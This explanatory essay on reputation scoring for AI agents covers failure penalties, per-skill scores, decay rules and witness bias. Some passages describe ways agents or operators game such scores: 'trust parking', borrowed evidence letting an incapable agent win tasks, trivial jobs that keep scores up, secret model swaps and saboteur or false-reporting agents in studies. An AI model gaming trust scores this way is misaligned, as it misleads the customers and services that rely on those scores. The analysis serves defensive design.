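Some designers think a failure should lower an agent's score more than a success raises it. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents that both cooperate and compete, makes trust fall three times as fast as it rises. In its simulations, trust takes about 60 steps of cooperation to rise from 0.2 to near its maximum, and about 15 steps of betrayal to fall from the maximum to almost nothing. The paper bases the ratio on research into marriages, repeated games and customers' reactions to faulty products. Those studies describe how people respond to being let down, so they don't show that a score using the same ratio would predict how well an agent does its next job.

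In the Beta model, the change is to add ω to β for each failure instead of 1. An agent with true reliability ρ collects about ρn good reports and (1 − ρ)n bad ones over n jobs. As n grows the prior stops mattering, and the mean settles at

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and one that succeeds half the time settles at 0.25. The score is no longer a probability, so a customer who reads 0.75 as "fails one time in four" will think the failure rate is two and a half times what it is. Anyone who knows ω can convert the score back to a success rate, but a customer comparing scores from two services with different penalties may not know that they need to.

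The heavier penalty can be justified if failures cost more than successes gain. If a good job is worth $50 to a customer and a bad one costs $150, hiring the agent pays on average when ρ is above 0.75, which is exactly when the penalized score is above 0.5. But the penalty factor of 3 then reflects this customer's costs, and another customer might lose $5,000 from a bad job. It seems better to publish the probability and let each customer decide how high it must be.

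In the long run, a fixed penalty for failures lowers every score but leaves steady agents in the same order. It changes the order mainly when records are short, and then it favours agents with short, clean records. With equal weights, an agent with twenty successes and two failures has a mean of 0.875, ahead of an agent with five successes and no failures, at 0.857. With ω = 3, the first agent drops to 0.75 and falls behind. In a system like Cairn's, tripling the failures would also raise the effective evidence from 22 to 26, which would increase confidence without any new reports. A service that uses the penalty should calculate confidence from the original weights.

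The penalty is more clearly useful against agents that misbehave on purpose and offset it with good conduct. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that could report one another for breaking rules, and scored each agent on the accuracy of its reports. Each agent starts with a score of 2/3. To stay at or above that level, it needs two accurate reports for every false one if both count equally, and six if false reports count triple. But an agent that keeps to that ratio can continue making false reports indefinitely.

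Ye and Steinhardt therefore made the penalty grow with each false report. The first counts 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. Offsetting ten false reports then takes 330 accurate ones, compared with 60 under the fixed triple penalty. In simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery, the growing penalty did better than equal weighting in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and attacker. In a further test, starting the penalty at 1 instead of 3 was never the best choice, but each combination had only four runs, so the ideal starting value remains uncertain.

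This rule would be harsh if applied to ordinary work. An honest agent can nearly always avoid false accusations, but every agent makes mistakes, and under a growing penalty any constant rate of mistakes eventually drives the score to zero as the agent does more jobs. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would score about 0.86 after 1,000 jobs and 0.40 after 10,000, unless its old failures counted for less over time.

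### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

A single score also assumes that every past job is evidence of how well the agent will do the next one. Marsh already recognised that it may not be, by distinguishing general from situational trust. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a "reputation card" for each kind of work, showing its success rate, how recent the evidence is and how rigorously it was checked. The paper describes a design but reports no experiments.

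Chishti and colleagues give the example of a customer who needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. A veteran agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 per cent success rate confirmed by automated tests, and ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks, with 88 per cent success, and 30 security audits reviewed by human experts, with 85 per cent success. A single score would probably favour the veteran. With separate cards for debugging and security audits, the customer ignores the debugging work, and Chishti and colleagues conclude that the newer agent is the better choice.

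Separating the records doesn't produce that answer by itself. If the veteran passed all ten of its scanner checks, its security record has a Wilson bound of 0.72, against 0.68 for the newer agent, and Cairn's formula also puts the veteran slightly ahead. But if a scanner check counts for half as much as an expert review, the veteran's bound falls to 0.57 and the newer agent leads. Chishti and colleagues want stronger checks to count for more, and rank them from static analysis (inspecting code without running it) to automated tests to expert review. They don't say how much more each should count, and the choice of agent here depends on that.

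Other proposals also separate reputation by skill or topic. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed statements from other agents about particular skills. *TrustFlow* (2026) represents reputation as a list of numbers, one for each topic, so that an agent can be strong in both medicine and data science. Jlassi and colleagues apply the strictest rule. An agent that has earned trust in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 the first time it acts in medicine, regardless of its average elsewhere. This prevents a good programmer from overruling a medical specialist and limits the damage if someone takes over a trusted agent.

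Scoring each kind of work separately leaves less evidence for each score. If Birch's forty reports were spread equally over four kinds of work, with nine successes in ten for each, its final score under Cairn's formula would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, and its Wilson bound from 0.77 to 0.60, even though Birch would be just as reliable as before. Dividing the work more finely, for instance by currency or size of invoice, would make each record more relevant but even shorter.

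Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured what the separation might gain. They took published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in apps, and sorted the tasks into seven groups by main app. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each group gave 0.784. Different agents did best at phone tasks and at payments. Even this modest gain is probably overstated, because they used the same results to choose the agents and to grade the choice. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

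Separate scores help most when an agent's ability varies greatly from skill to skill. They also need enough evidence for each skill, or a way to borrow some from related skills. Xia and Wang tested borrowing in a simulation with only one result per agent for each skill. Fully separate scores led to choices that fell short of the best available agent by 0.176 on average, and borrowing cut the shortfall to 0.107. They recommend counting evidence from a related skill at a tenth of its weight. Birch's ten reports on one kind of work would gain the equivalent of three more from the other thirty, provided that agents good at one kind of work tend to be good at the other.

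But borrowing has a serious weakness. Xia and Wang calculate a score as the weighted average of an agent's results, with no prior. If an agent has one perfect result in an easy skill and none in a harder one, its estimated score in the harder skill is (0.1 × 1) / 0.1 = 1, because the small weight cancels out. In a test on the AppWorld data, an agent with no ability at phone tasks won all of them this way, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94.

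A prior would remove the easiest form of this attack. Under Cairn's formula, one borrowed success at a tenth of its weight leaves the score at 0.50, with a confidence of 0.03. A thousand easy successes would still raise it to 0.98, so the attack would remain possible but take work. Xia and Wang's remedy is to ignore borrowed evidence for any agent with no direct results in the skill, which reduced the shortfall in their test to zero. The attacker can get around this by doing one real job in the harder skill, even badly, because the borrowed evidence then counts.

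## How trust fades without new evidence

The agent with twenty good reports and two bad ones scores 0.83 under Cairn's formula while those reports are fresh. If nobody files another report for a month, a customer has to decide how much weight to give the old ones. Decay rules differ in how they treat an agent that has no new reports, and their half-lives range from about twelve minutes to a year.

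### Why old reports lose value

An agent can change while its name stays the same. This can happen when it gets a new model, and Pelto points out that malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input or tampering with the model's training can also cause it.

Suppose Birch's operator switches to a cheaper model that does the invoice job properly only half the time, and customers keep filing one report a day. After thirty days, a score without decay combines the old 36 successes in 40 with about 15 in 30, and the Beta mean is still 0.72. With a half-life of three days, the old reports have almost no weight by then, and the mean is close to 0.5. If all forty old reports were fresh on the day of the switch, a half-life of ninety days gives a mean of 0.71, barely lower than with no decay.

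Decay also prevents early success from giving an agent permanent influence. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which agents vote on what to accept, and agents with better records have more voting weight. Without decay, an agent that did well in its first month could keep its extra weight for years.

A report's age is only a rough guide to its relevance, though. Taylor and colleagues describe older systems that give recent ratings more weight (REGRET and FIRE) and others that ignore ratings past a certain age (TRAVOS and HABIT). They point out that neither method is necessary where behaviour is stable, and that an old job of the same kind may be better evidence than a recent one of another kind. If Birch's model hasn't changed, a two-year-old report on an invoice check is more useful to the next invoice customer than yesterday's report on a translation.

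### Scores that fall to zero

In Pelto's protocol the score itself shrinks:

T(t) = T(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

T(t₀) is the score at the last update and λ is the decay rate. The default rate is 0.001 per second, which gives a half-life of 693 seconds, or about twelve minutes. The rate rises when the network is busy or when many agents show anomalies. When a new scan arrives, each agent that keeps a score for the scanned agent updates that score in three steps.

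1. It applies the decay since the last update.
2. It takes the worst of the scanner's three marks, M. If M is 0.3 or more, it multiplies the score by 1 − 0.4M and resets the count of consecutive clean scans, N, to zero. Otherwise N goes up by one.
3. It adds w × 0.05 × (1 − e^(−N/10)), where w is the weight of the scan. The score can't exceed 1.

A clean scan adds at most 0.05, and decay soon removes it. Even with full-weight scans on an idle network, an agent needs a clean scan roughly every 70 seconds to stay above 0.7, the level for "trusted" status. The draft counts a scan as missed only after five minutes. An agent with one clean scan every five minutes would therefore never miss one, but its score would still settle at about 0.19, well below the 0.4 at which quarantine begins.

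Agents also lose trust by going silent. Every agent must broadcast a signed "heartbeat" at least every two minutes, and after five minutes without one the others mark it as suspect. An agent is allowed two missed scans, but the next one halves its score and doubles its decay rate. If it goes silent in two or more kinds of activity at once for five minutes, its score drops by 40 per cent, because Pelto regards simultaneous silence as a strong sign of compromise. An operator can announce maintenance, but this excuses only missing heartbeats, and only for an hour.

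These rules may suit software meant to run continuously, where unexplained silence can be a sign of trouble, but they are harsh on an agent that works on demand. If its operator switches it off for the night with a score of 0.9, decay alone puts it in quarantine within fourteen minutes. To get out, it must pass an entry test and start again at 0.5, just like an agent quarantined for misconduct.

### Scores that return to a neutral prior

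Cairn fades the evidence and leaves the prior alone:

α = 1 + (α₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/h), and likewise for β

Here α₀ is the total at the last update, t is the time since then, and h is the half-life of three days. Subtracting 1 before the fading and adding it back afterwards keeps the two imaginary reports that every agent starts with from fading. If the agent with twenty good reports and two bad ones receives no new reports for six days, two half-lives pass and a quarter of the evidence remains.

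1. α = 1 + 20/4 = 6 and β = 1 + 2/4 = 1.5.
2. The mean is 6/7.5 = 0.80.
3. The effective evidence is 5.5, so the confidence is 5.5/8.5 = 0.65.
4. The final score is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.69.

After twelve days, the effective evidence has fallen to 1.4 reports and the score to 0.55. A bad record fades too. If an agent has two good reports and twenty bad ones, its score rises from 0.17 to 0.45 in twelve days without any good work. Customers may then start to use it again, and the score becomes a weaker deterrent against cheating.

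In Cairn, Chard and colleagues also discount reports by elapsed time, whereas the original Beta system discounts a report according to how many later reports have arrived. Under the Beta system, an agent that nobody reports on therefore keeps its score and its evidence indefinitely.

Jlassi and colleagues move the finished score towards 0.5, with a half-life of thirty days:

T = 0.5 + (T₀ − 0.5) × 2^(−t/30)

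T₀ is the score when new evidence stopped arriving. An agent that was right 20 times in 22 starts at 0.91 and falls to 0.70 after thirty days without evidence and 0.60 after sixty. This formula doesn't change the counts of right and wrong outcomes. If those counts never decay, as the equations imply, a single success after a year without evidence would raise the score from 0.50 back to 0.91. In Cairn, the same success would raise it only to 0.54, the score of a newcomer with one good report.

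Whether 0.5 is neutral depends on the other agents in the market. If most of them succeed nine times in ten, a quiet agent whose score returns to 0.5 looks much worse than a typical one, but if most unfamiliar agents are swindlers, 0.5 is too high. The confidence value beside Cairn's score helps only the customers who read it.

### Means that stay put while the evidence shrinks

Johnson multiplies both totals by the same factor, including the part that comes from the prior:

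α = α₀ × e^(−δt) and β = β₀ × e^(−δt)

The mean, α/(α + β), doesn't change without new reports. The agent with twenty good reports and two bad ones keeps its mean of 0.875, while α + β halves about every 69 rounds at a decay rate δ of 0.01 per round. FIRE behaves similarly, because a weighted average stays the same when all its weights shrink by the same factor.

Johnson intends decay to ensure that agents must keep participating to have high influence. But the formula for voting weight combines the mean with a network-wide trust score and does not depend on how much evidence remains. An agent can therefore leave for a year and return with its voting weight intact.

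But the agent's next outcome will matter far more than usual. When the record is fresh, one failure lowers the mean from 0.875 to 0.84. After about 350 rounds without new evidence, or five half-lives, the same failure lowers it to 0.375. After the same gap, a single success would raise the mean of an agent with the opposite record, two good outcomes and twenty bad, from 0.125 to about 0.625. The prior normally prevents such swings, but here it has faded along with the recorded outcomes.

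The rule works better for a customer who uses a lower bound instead of the mean. For 20 successes in 22, the Wilson bound is 0.72. At the same success rate, it falls to 0.49 with a quarter of the evidence and 0.22 with a sixteenth. A bad agent gains nothing by waiting, because its bound falls too.

The table applies each rule to a good agent that starts at 0.83 and a bad one that starts at 0.17. Cairn's score moves slowly at first because half of 22 reports is still a fair amount of evidence.

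| Rule | Good agent after 1 half-life | After 2 | After 4 | Bad agent after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls to zero | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Evidence fades, prior stays (Cairn) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finished score returns to 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Mean stays put | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

For agents that customers hire only occasionally, Cairn's rule seems the most sensible of the four. Without new evidence, the customer becomes less certain about the agent, and both the score and the confidence reflect that.

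### Different half-lives for different qualities

*Trust Tensors*, an introduction to the Web4 proposal, describes three scores that each participant has in each role. Talent, meaning aptitude, has a half-life of 365 days. Training, meaning acquired knowledge, has a half-life of 180 days. Temperament, which covers reliability and ethics, has a half-life of 30 days. The half-lives differ because, according to the page, aptitude lasts, knowledge fades, and people have to show good character again every month.

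All three scores decay towards zero. The page's example is a data analyst with scores of 0.85 for Talent, 0.90 for Training and 0.95 for Temperament. With the weights for that role, these combine to about 0.89. After 180 days without work, the three scores would be about 0.60, 0.45 and 0.015, and the combined score 0.40. An analyst with a nearly perfect reliability record would have the same Temperament score as a habitual liar. Decay towards a neutral prior would avoid this.

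The reasoning also fits people better than software. An unchanged model doesn't lose skill from lack of practice, and replacing it may change all three qualities at once. Separate half-lives would still make sense for qualities that change at different speeds. For example, an agent's response time can vary from hour to hour with the load on its servers, while its accuracy may hold steady until the model is replaced.

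### When the model changes under the same name

If the main danger is a new model, a service can respond when the model changes instead of waiting for trust to fade. Mittal proposes that a new version should expire all earlier evidence and require a fresh evaluation. An agent's claims about its abilities would also have a time limit, thirty days in Mittal's example, after which customers would discount or recheck them. The score of the agent with twenty good reports and two bad ones would drop to 0.5 on the day of an update.

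Discarding old evidence at each update puts careful operators at a disadvantage. An operator that updates its agent monthly could never show more than a month of evidence, so it might delay useful updates or not declare them. An operator with a bad record, however, could erase it by declaring a new version. A service could compromise by keeping the old evidence at a tenth of its weight, as Xia and Wang suggest for evidence from related skills. The agent in the example would then score 0.59 after the update, with a confidence of 0.42.

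*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores skills, the packages that give agents new abilities such as searching the web or handling files. A package's score halves about every 69 days after its last update, because neglected software accumulates unpatched security holes. The decay starts over once the package has been updated and evaluated again. Updates therefore help a package's score, whereas in Mittal's scheme they count against an agent. Both approaches can be right, since a new model may behave differently from the old one, and an unchanged package may become unsafe as attackers find its flaws.

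Under Bhardwaj's decay, a package's label depends on its faded score, so even a package that starts with a perfect score loses the label "formally verified" after 29 days. After 139 days it is labelled "unsigned", although its signature is still there.

An operator who secretly swaps models avoids this expiry and keeps the old record until new reports outweigh it. Chard and colleagues simulated an extreme case, in which agents answered correctly for a while and then always answered wrongly. Cairn's scoring detected 95 per cent of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. A swap that lowers an agent's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent would be much harder to detect, partly because fast decay leaves few reports to compare.

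### The most evidence a fading record can hold

Decay puts a ceiling on how much a service can know about an agent. A report that is t days old counts for 2^(−t/h) of a full report. If reports arrive at a steady rate of r a day, adding up the weights of all past reports gives

effective evidence ≈ r × h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × r × h

With one report a day and a half-life of three days, an agent's reports together carry the weight of 4.3 new ones on average. The total is 3.8 just before a new report and 4.8 just after it, and it stays in that range whether the agent has been working for a month or for ten years.

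The ceiling also limits the score. In Cairn, an agent with a perfect report every day never scores above 0.72, and it would need about five perfect reports a day to reach 0.90. An agent with one report a week never has more than 1.25 reports of effective evidence, which gives a confidence of 0.29. That is just under Cairn's default minimum for recommendations, so under that setting Cairn would never recommend the agent, however good its work.

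A ninety-day half-life raises the ceiling for one report a day to 130 and makes the record steadier. If an agent consistently succeeds at 90% of its tasks, its weighted success rate will typically stray from 0.90 by about 0.10 with a three-day half-life and by about 0.02 with a ninety-day one. But the longer half-life also makes the record slower to reflect Birch's new model. No half-life is best for both steadiness and quick reaction, and a sensible choice depends on how often agents change and how often customers report on them.

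### A test with negotiating models

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tests several rates of forgetting on the same evidence. In its experiments, five language models play the parties to a negotiation, such as a delivery company, a transport department and a couriers' guild. A deal consists of one of four options on each of five issues, and it passes if four of the five parties accept it. The same parties play twenty games, and one of them secretly aims for every negotiation to fail.

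After each game, a program takes each honest agent's counts of the others' good and bad conduct, scales each pair of counts so that it adds up to 1, and combines it with the earlier evidence:

new total = γ × old total + evidence from this game

The forgetting factor γ is the fraction of old evidence kept after each game. At 0.9, the value in the main experiments, evidence loses half its weight in about 6.6 games, and total evidence stays below 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The score therefore stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

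The researchers then recalculated the scores with other values of γ. They counted a detection whenever an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than every other party. The mistakes listed in the table are cases where an honest party scored below the saboteur.

| Forgetting factor | Half-life in games | Detections | Mistakes | Average gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
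| 0.7 | 1.9 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | no forgetting | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.30 |

Very fast forgetting did worst, but the difference between γ at 0.9 and no forgetting was only 1.2 percentage points. The comparison was offline and used evidence from games the agents had played with γ at 0.9. With other scores, the agents might have voted differently and produced different evidence. The saboteur also kept the same aim through all twenty games, so old evidence stayed relevant and forgetting had little chance to help. The test therefore doesn't show how well any of these values would work with an agent that changes.

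In the same study, how the agents used the scores mattered more than the rate of forgetting. The paper concentrates on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, their agents had identified the saboteur in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. Yet agents that only received trust scores did not reach significantly more deals than agents without them. Explicit advice on using the scores in proposals and votes raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent, and Gemini's by up to 16.

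The researchers tested whether the advice helped only by producing better scores. They gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. In the setting with fewer hard bargainers, agreement was still 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than without the advice. When every score was fixed at 0.5 or set at random, the same advice brought no reliable gain over having no scores.

### Half-lives that nobody has tested

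The other half-lives are design choices. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn against several kinds of dishonest agent but didn't vary its three-day half-life. Jlassi and colleagues varied the weight given to trust but kept its half-life fixed at thirty days. Johnson says that 0.01 per round may not be the best rate and leaves the question to later work. Web4 gives reasons for its three half-lives but no data. Bhardwaj connects the 69 days to research on open-source packages that found significantly more unfixed security holes after three to six months of neglect.

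Pelto's draft gives a default and a permitted range for dozens of settings but doesn't report testing any of them. Some of the settings conflict. A new agent needs a score of 0.7 to leave probation, but its score can't exceed 0.5 during probation, or 0.65 if a verified human backs it.

A service with a log of past ratings, such as Cairn's, could test half-lives fairly easily. It would calculate each agent's score just before every report, using half-lives such as three, thirty and ninety days, and see which score best predicted the report. The best half-life may differ between a busy search tool and an agent that gets one job a month.

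### How decay misfires

Honest agents lose standing when they have no work. An agent that prepares annual accounts might earn twenty good reports and two bad ones every January. With a three-day half-life, its record is practically gone by the end of February, and it looks like a newcomer to next January's customers. A patient customer can still find last year's reports in Cairn's log, but an automated customer that filters by confidence will exclude the agent without checking them.

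Decay also gives agents a reason to do trivial work just to maintain their scores. In Cairn, about five full-weight reports a day are enough to maintain 22 reports of effective evidence, and the formula doesn't account for how difficult the jobs were. An agent could keep a high score by doing five trivial lookups a day for satisfied customers until someone offers it a large contract. In addition to the puzzles and the minimum variety of text, Pelto's protocol checks for this by flagging agents whose scan results stay almost identical for more than ten measurement periods, since genuine work usually varies. An honest agent with a monotonous job might also be flagged.

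When the rate of decay depends on the kind of activity, an agent can build up trust in an activity where it decays slowly, then use it in one where it decays quickly. Pelto calls this "trust parking". The draft allows rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 per second, which correspond to half-lives of almost two hours and just over a minute. An agent that earns a score of 0.9 in an archive with the slowest rate still has 0.63 after an idle hour, compared with 0.02 at the default rate. Because the protocol keeps a single score for each agent, the agent keeps that 0.63 if it then moves to handling payments. Fast decay will soon reduce the score, but perhaps not before the first payment. The draft advises customers to look for recent activity of the relevant kind and leaves a formal remedy to a later version. Separate scores for each kind of work, like those of Jlassi and colleagues, prevent the problem.

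Stored copies of a score can also mislead. Cairn applies decay whenever someone requests a score, but it saves the result only when a new rating arrives. Chard and colleagues found that the live score drifts smoothly, while a saved copy stays the same for days and then jumps. Suppose a program stored the score of 0.83 and the agent was then silent for twelve days. A perfect rating then raises the live score from 0.55 to 0.61, but the program's copy drops from 0.83 to 0.61, as if the good report had lowered it. Chard and colleagues advise users to treat every score as an observation made at a particular time and to fetch a new one before acting. A program that stored the two totals, the time and the half-life could also calculate the current score itself, but it would miss any reports that had arrived since.

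## Whether real witnesses report honestly and independently

The scoring and decay formulas treat every report as accurate, but real customers' reports can still give a false picture of an agent. Suppose Birch does 100 jobs and satisfies 80 customers. If 70 per cent of the satisfied customers file a report and only 20 per cent of the others do, the scoring service receives 56 good reports and 4 bad ones. The Beta mean is then 0.92, although the true satisfaction rate is 0.80. This error arises even though every report is honest, and more reports of the same kind would only narrow the Beta distribution around the wrong value.

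### Silence and courtesy on eBay

Something like this seems to have happened on eBay. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied 36,233 sales of items listed on one day in February 1999. Buyers commented on 51.7 per cent of the sales within six weeks, which is a lot considering how little they had to gain. Of those comments, 99.1 per cent were positive, 0.3 per cent neutral and 0.6 per cent negative.

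Most of these buyers may have been happy. But buyers and sellers could rate each other, and each rating appeared at once, so a seller could respond to a complaint by complaining about the buyer. Buyers left a neutral or negative rating in 0.07 per cent of cases when a satisfied seller rated first, compared with 0.81 per cent when a satisfied seller waited or never rated. Early praise may have discouraged complaints, but sellers who rate promptly may also serve their customers better. Resnick and Zeckhauser call the pattern a "High Courtesy Equilibrium", in which people praise a stranger if they can and otherwise tend to say nothing.

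*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found clearer signs of retaliation in 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. The buyer's and seller's ratings had a correlation of 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had given them a negative one, and after three days if the buyer had given them a positive one.

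Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2 per cent of the cases in which both sides rated, but the threat of it can deter complaints even if sellers rarely retaliate. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 per cent of eBay transactions. That figure depends on assumptions about the views of buyers who left no feedback, but it is far above the share of buyers who complained.

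The few complaints that buyers made were informative. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's model, a seller with no record had a 1.91 per cent chance of a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. A seller with 100 positive ratings had a 0.18 per cent chance, and adding three complaints to that record raised it to 0.53 per cent. eBay's headline score, positives minus negatives, was 100 without the complaints and 97 with them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) are more optimistic in *Learning from Online Ratings*. In their model, calibrated to eBay data, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95 per cent probability. However, Resnick and Zeckhauser could test their prediction only against later ratings, so a seller who intimidates buyers would look good in both the record and the test.

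An automatic witness such as Cairn's judge model could prevent much of the underreporting, because it can report on every call without anyone deciding to complain. But the customer's operator can still switch the reports off, and it has the same reason to stay quiet as an eBay buyer if it depends on one supplier or if the supplier rates the operator's own agents in return.

### Ratings that rise without better work

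Ratings that start out candid may not stay that way. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

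Freelancers may have improved over those years, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other measures of satisfaction. For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15 per cent of employers said privately that they probably or definitely would not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 per cent gave four stars or more in public. Average private ratings later fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

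Filippas and colleagues used the written comments to study a longer period. They trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The wording became more favourable, but much less so than the star ratings, and they attribute more than half of the rise in ratings over six years to falling standards. If employers also began to write more kindly without being more satisfied, the true share is higher.

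They argue that a bad rating does more harm as bad ratings become rarer. Four stars is respectable when the average is 3.7 but damaging when it is 4.85, so an employer who doesn't want to hurt a freelancer, or deal with an angry one, gives five, which raises the average further. The platform later tested this explanation unintentionally when it published the private ratings in anonymous batches. Those ratings began to rise immediately, although the written comments barely changed.

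A scoring service for agents is likely to face the same pressure to inflate ratings wherever people choose the ratings and low scores lose an agent work. Inflation also changes what a score means. If customers give 0.95 to nearly everything that works, an agent that every customer honestly rates 0.8 is probably among the worst in the market.

### Paying witnesses for honest reports

Paying witnesses more for honest reports would make courtesy matter less, but a service often can't check which reports are honest. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's report.

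Suppose a new agent is equally likely to be reliable, doing 90 per cent of jobs well, or unreliable, doing 30 per cent well. The furniture importer and a hotel each hire it once. Before anyone has seen its work, the chance that the hotel's job goes well is 0.6. If the importer's job goes well, the agent is more likely to be reliable, and the chance for the hotel rises to 0.75. If the importer's job goes badly, the chance for the hotel falls to 0.375.

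The service makes this calculation for the importer. It converts the importer's report into a forecast *f* of the hotel's report, either 0.75 or 0.375, and pays

payment = $1 × (1 − (x − f)²)

where *x* is 1 if the hotel reports a good job and 0 if it reports a bad one. This is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by giving the forecast they believe.

| Importer reports | Hotel reports good | Hotel reports bad |
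|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| Bad | $0.61 | $0.86 |

Now suppose the importer's job went badly and the hotel will report honestly.

1. An honest report earns the importer 0.375 × $0.61 + 0.625 × $0.86 = $0.77 on average.
2. A false favourable report earns 0.375 × $0.94 + 0.625 × $0.44 = $0.63.

Honesty is worth 14 cents to the witness, whether the job went well or badly. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no witness gains by lying as long as the others tell the truth. The service can increase the payments to outweigh other motives. If the importer expects a complaint to cost it $5 in goodwill, the payments must be about 36 times larger, so a single report could cost the service more than $30, which is a lot for a $150 job.

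Payments can also counter laziness. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) describe workers who label websites for a fee per task and can raise their hourly pay by not looking closely. Under peer prediction, careless workers earn less per task because their reports predict the next report badly.

But there are other equilibria besides honest reporting. If both witnesses always report good work, each collects $0.94 every time, compared with an average of $0.79 for honesty, and neither can earn more by switching alone. Always reporting bad work is also an equilibrium, and pays each witness $0.86. In both cases the reports give no information about the work because they no longer depend on it. For the method to work, the service must also know the 90 per cent, the 30 per cent and the even odds in advance, which is much of what a reputation system is supposed to find out.

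Later designs use reports on several agents and reward witnesses for how often their reports on the same agent agree, minus how often their reports on unrelated agents agree. In the example, honest witnesses agree 70 per cent of the time about the same agent and 52 per cent of the time about unrelated ones, so their net reward is 0.18. Witnesses who always report good work agree 100 per cent of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

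Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking respondents to predict others' answers as well as give their own. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If witnesses expect 5 per cent of customers to complain and 15 per cent do, complaining scores well even though most customers were content. This removes the incentive to follow the majority, but it needs many people to answer the same question, and most jobs an agent does have only one customer.

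All these payments reward agreement of some kind, but witnesses can agree for reasons other than the quality of the work. If the importer and the hotel use the same language model to grade their jobs, and that model overrates neatly formatted work, their reports will agree more often than chance and both will earn the reward.

### How many independent witnesses a panel contains

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose *n* witnesses are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if one witness's mistake gives no hint about another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each witness's error has variance σ², their average has variance

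σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of *m* independent witnesses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten witnesses whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent witnesses. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Witnesses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
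|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A service that overlooks this will overstate its confidence. Under Cairn's formula, ten full-weight reports give a confidence of 0.77, but 1.8 reports give 0.38. The calculation fits best when several judges grade the same work. When they grade different jobs, luck averages out across the jobs, but a shared blind spot, such as failing to notice missed duplicates, still affects every report.

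Recent measurements place language models close to the right-hand side of the table. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers three sets of 1,000 questions about what short texts imply. Each question had already been answered by 100 people. On the main set, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

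"Wrong" in this test means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, and some of the questions have no clear answer. But Kohli found much the same on a test with definite answers, where the nine models were worth 2.0 judges. A larger panel didn't help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on similar questions and found between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when the aim was instead to reproduce how people's opinions divide.

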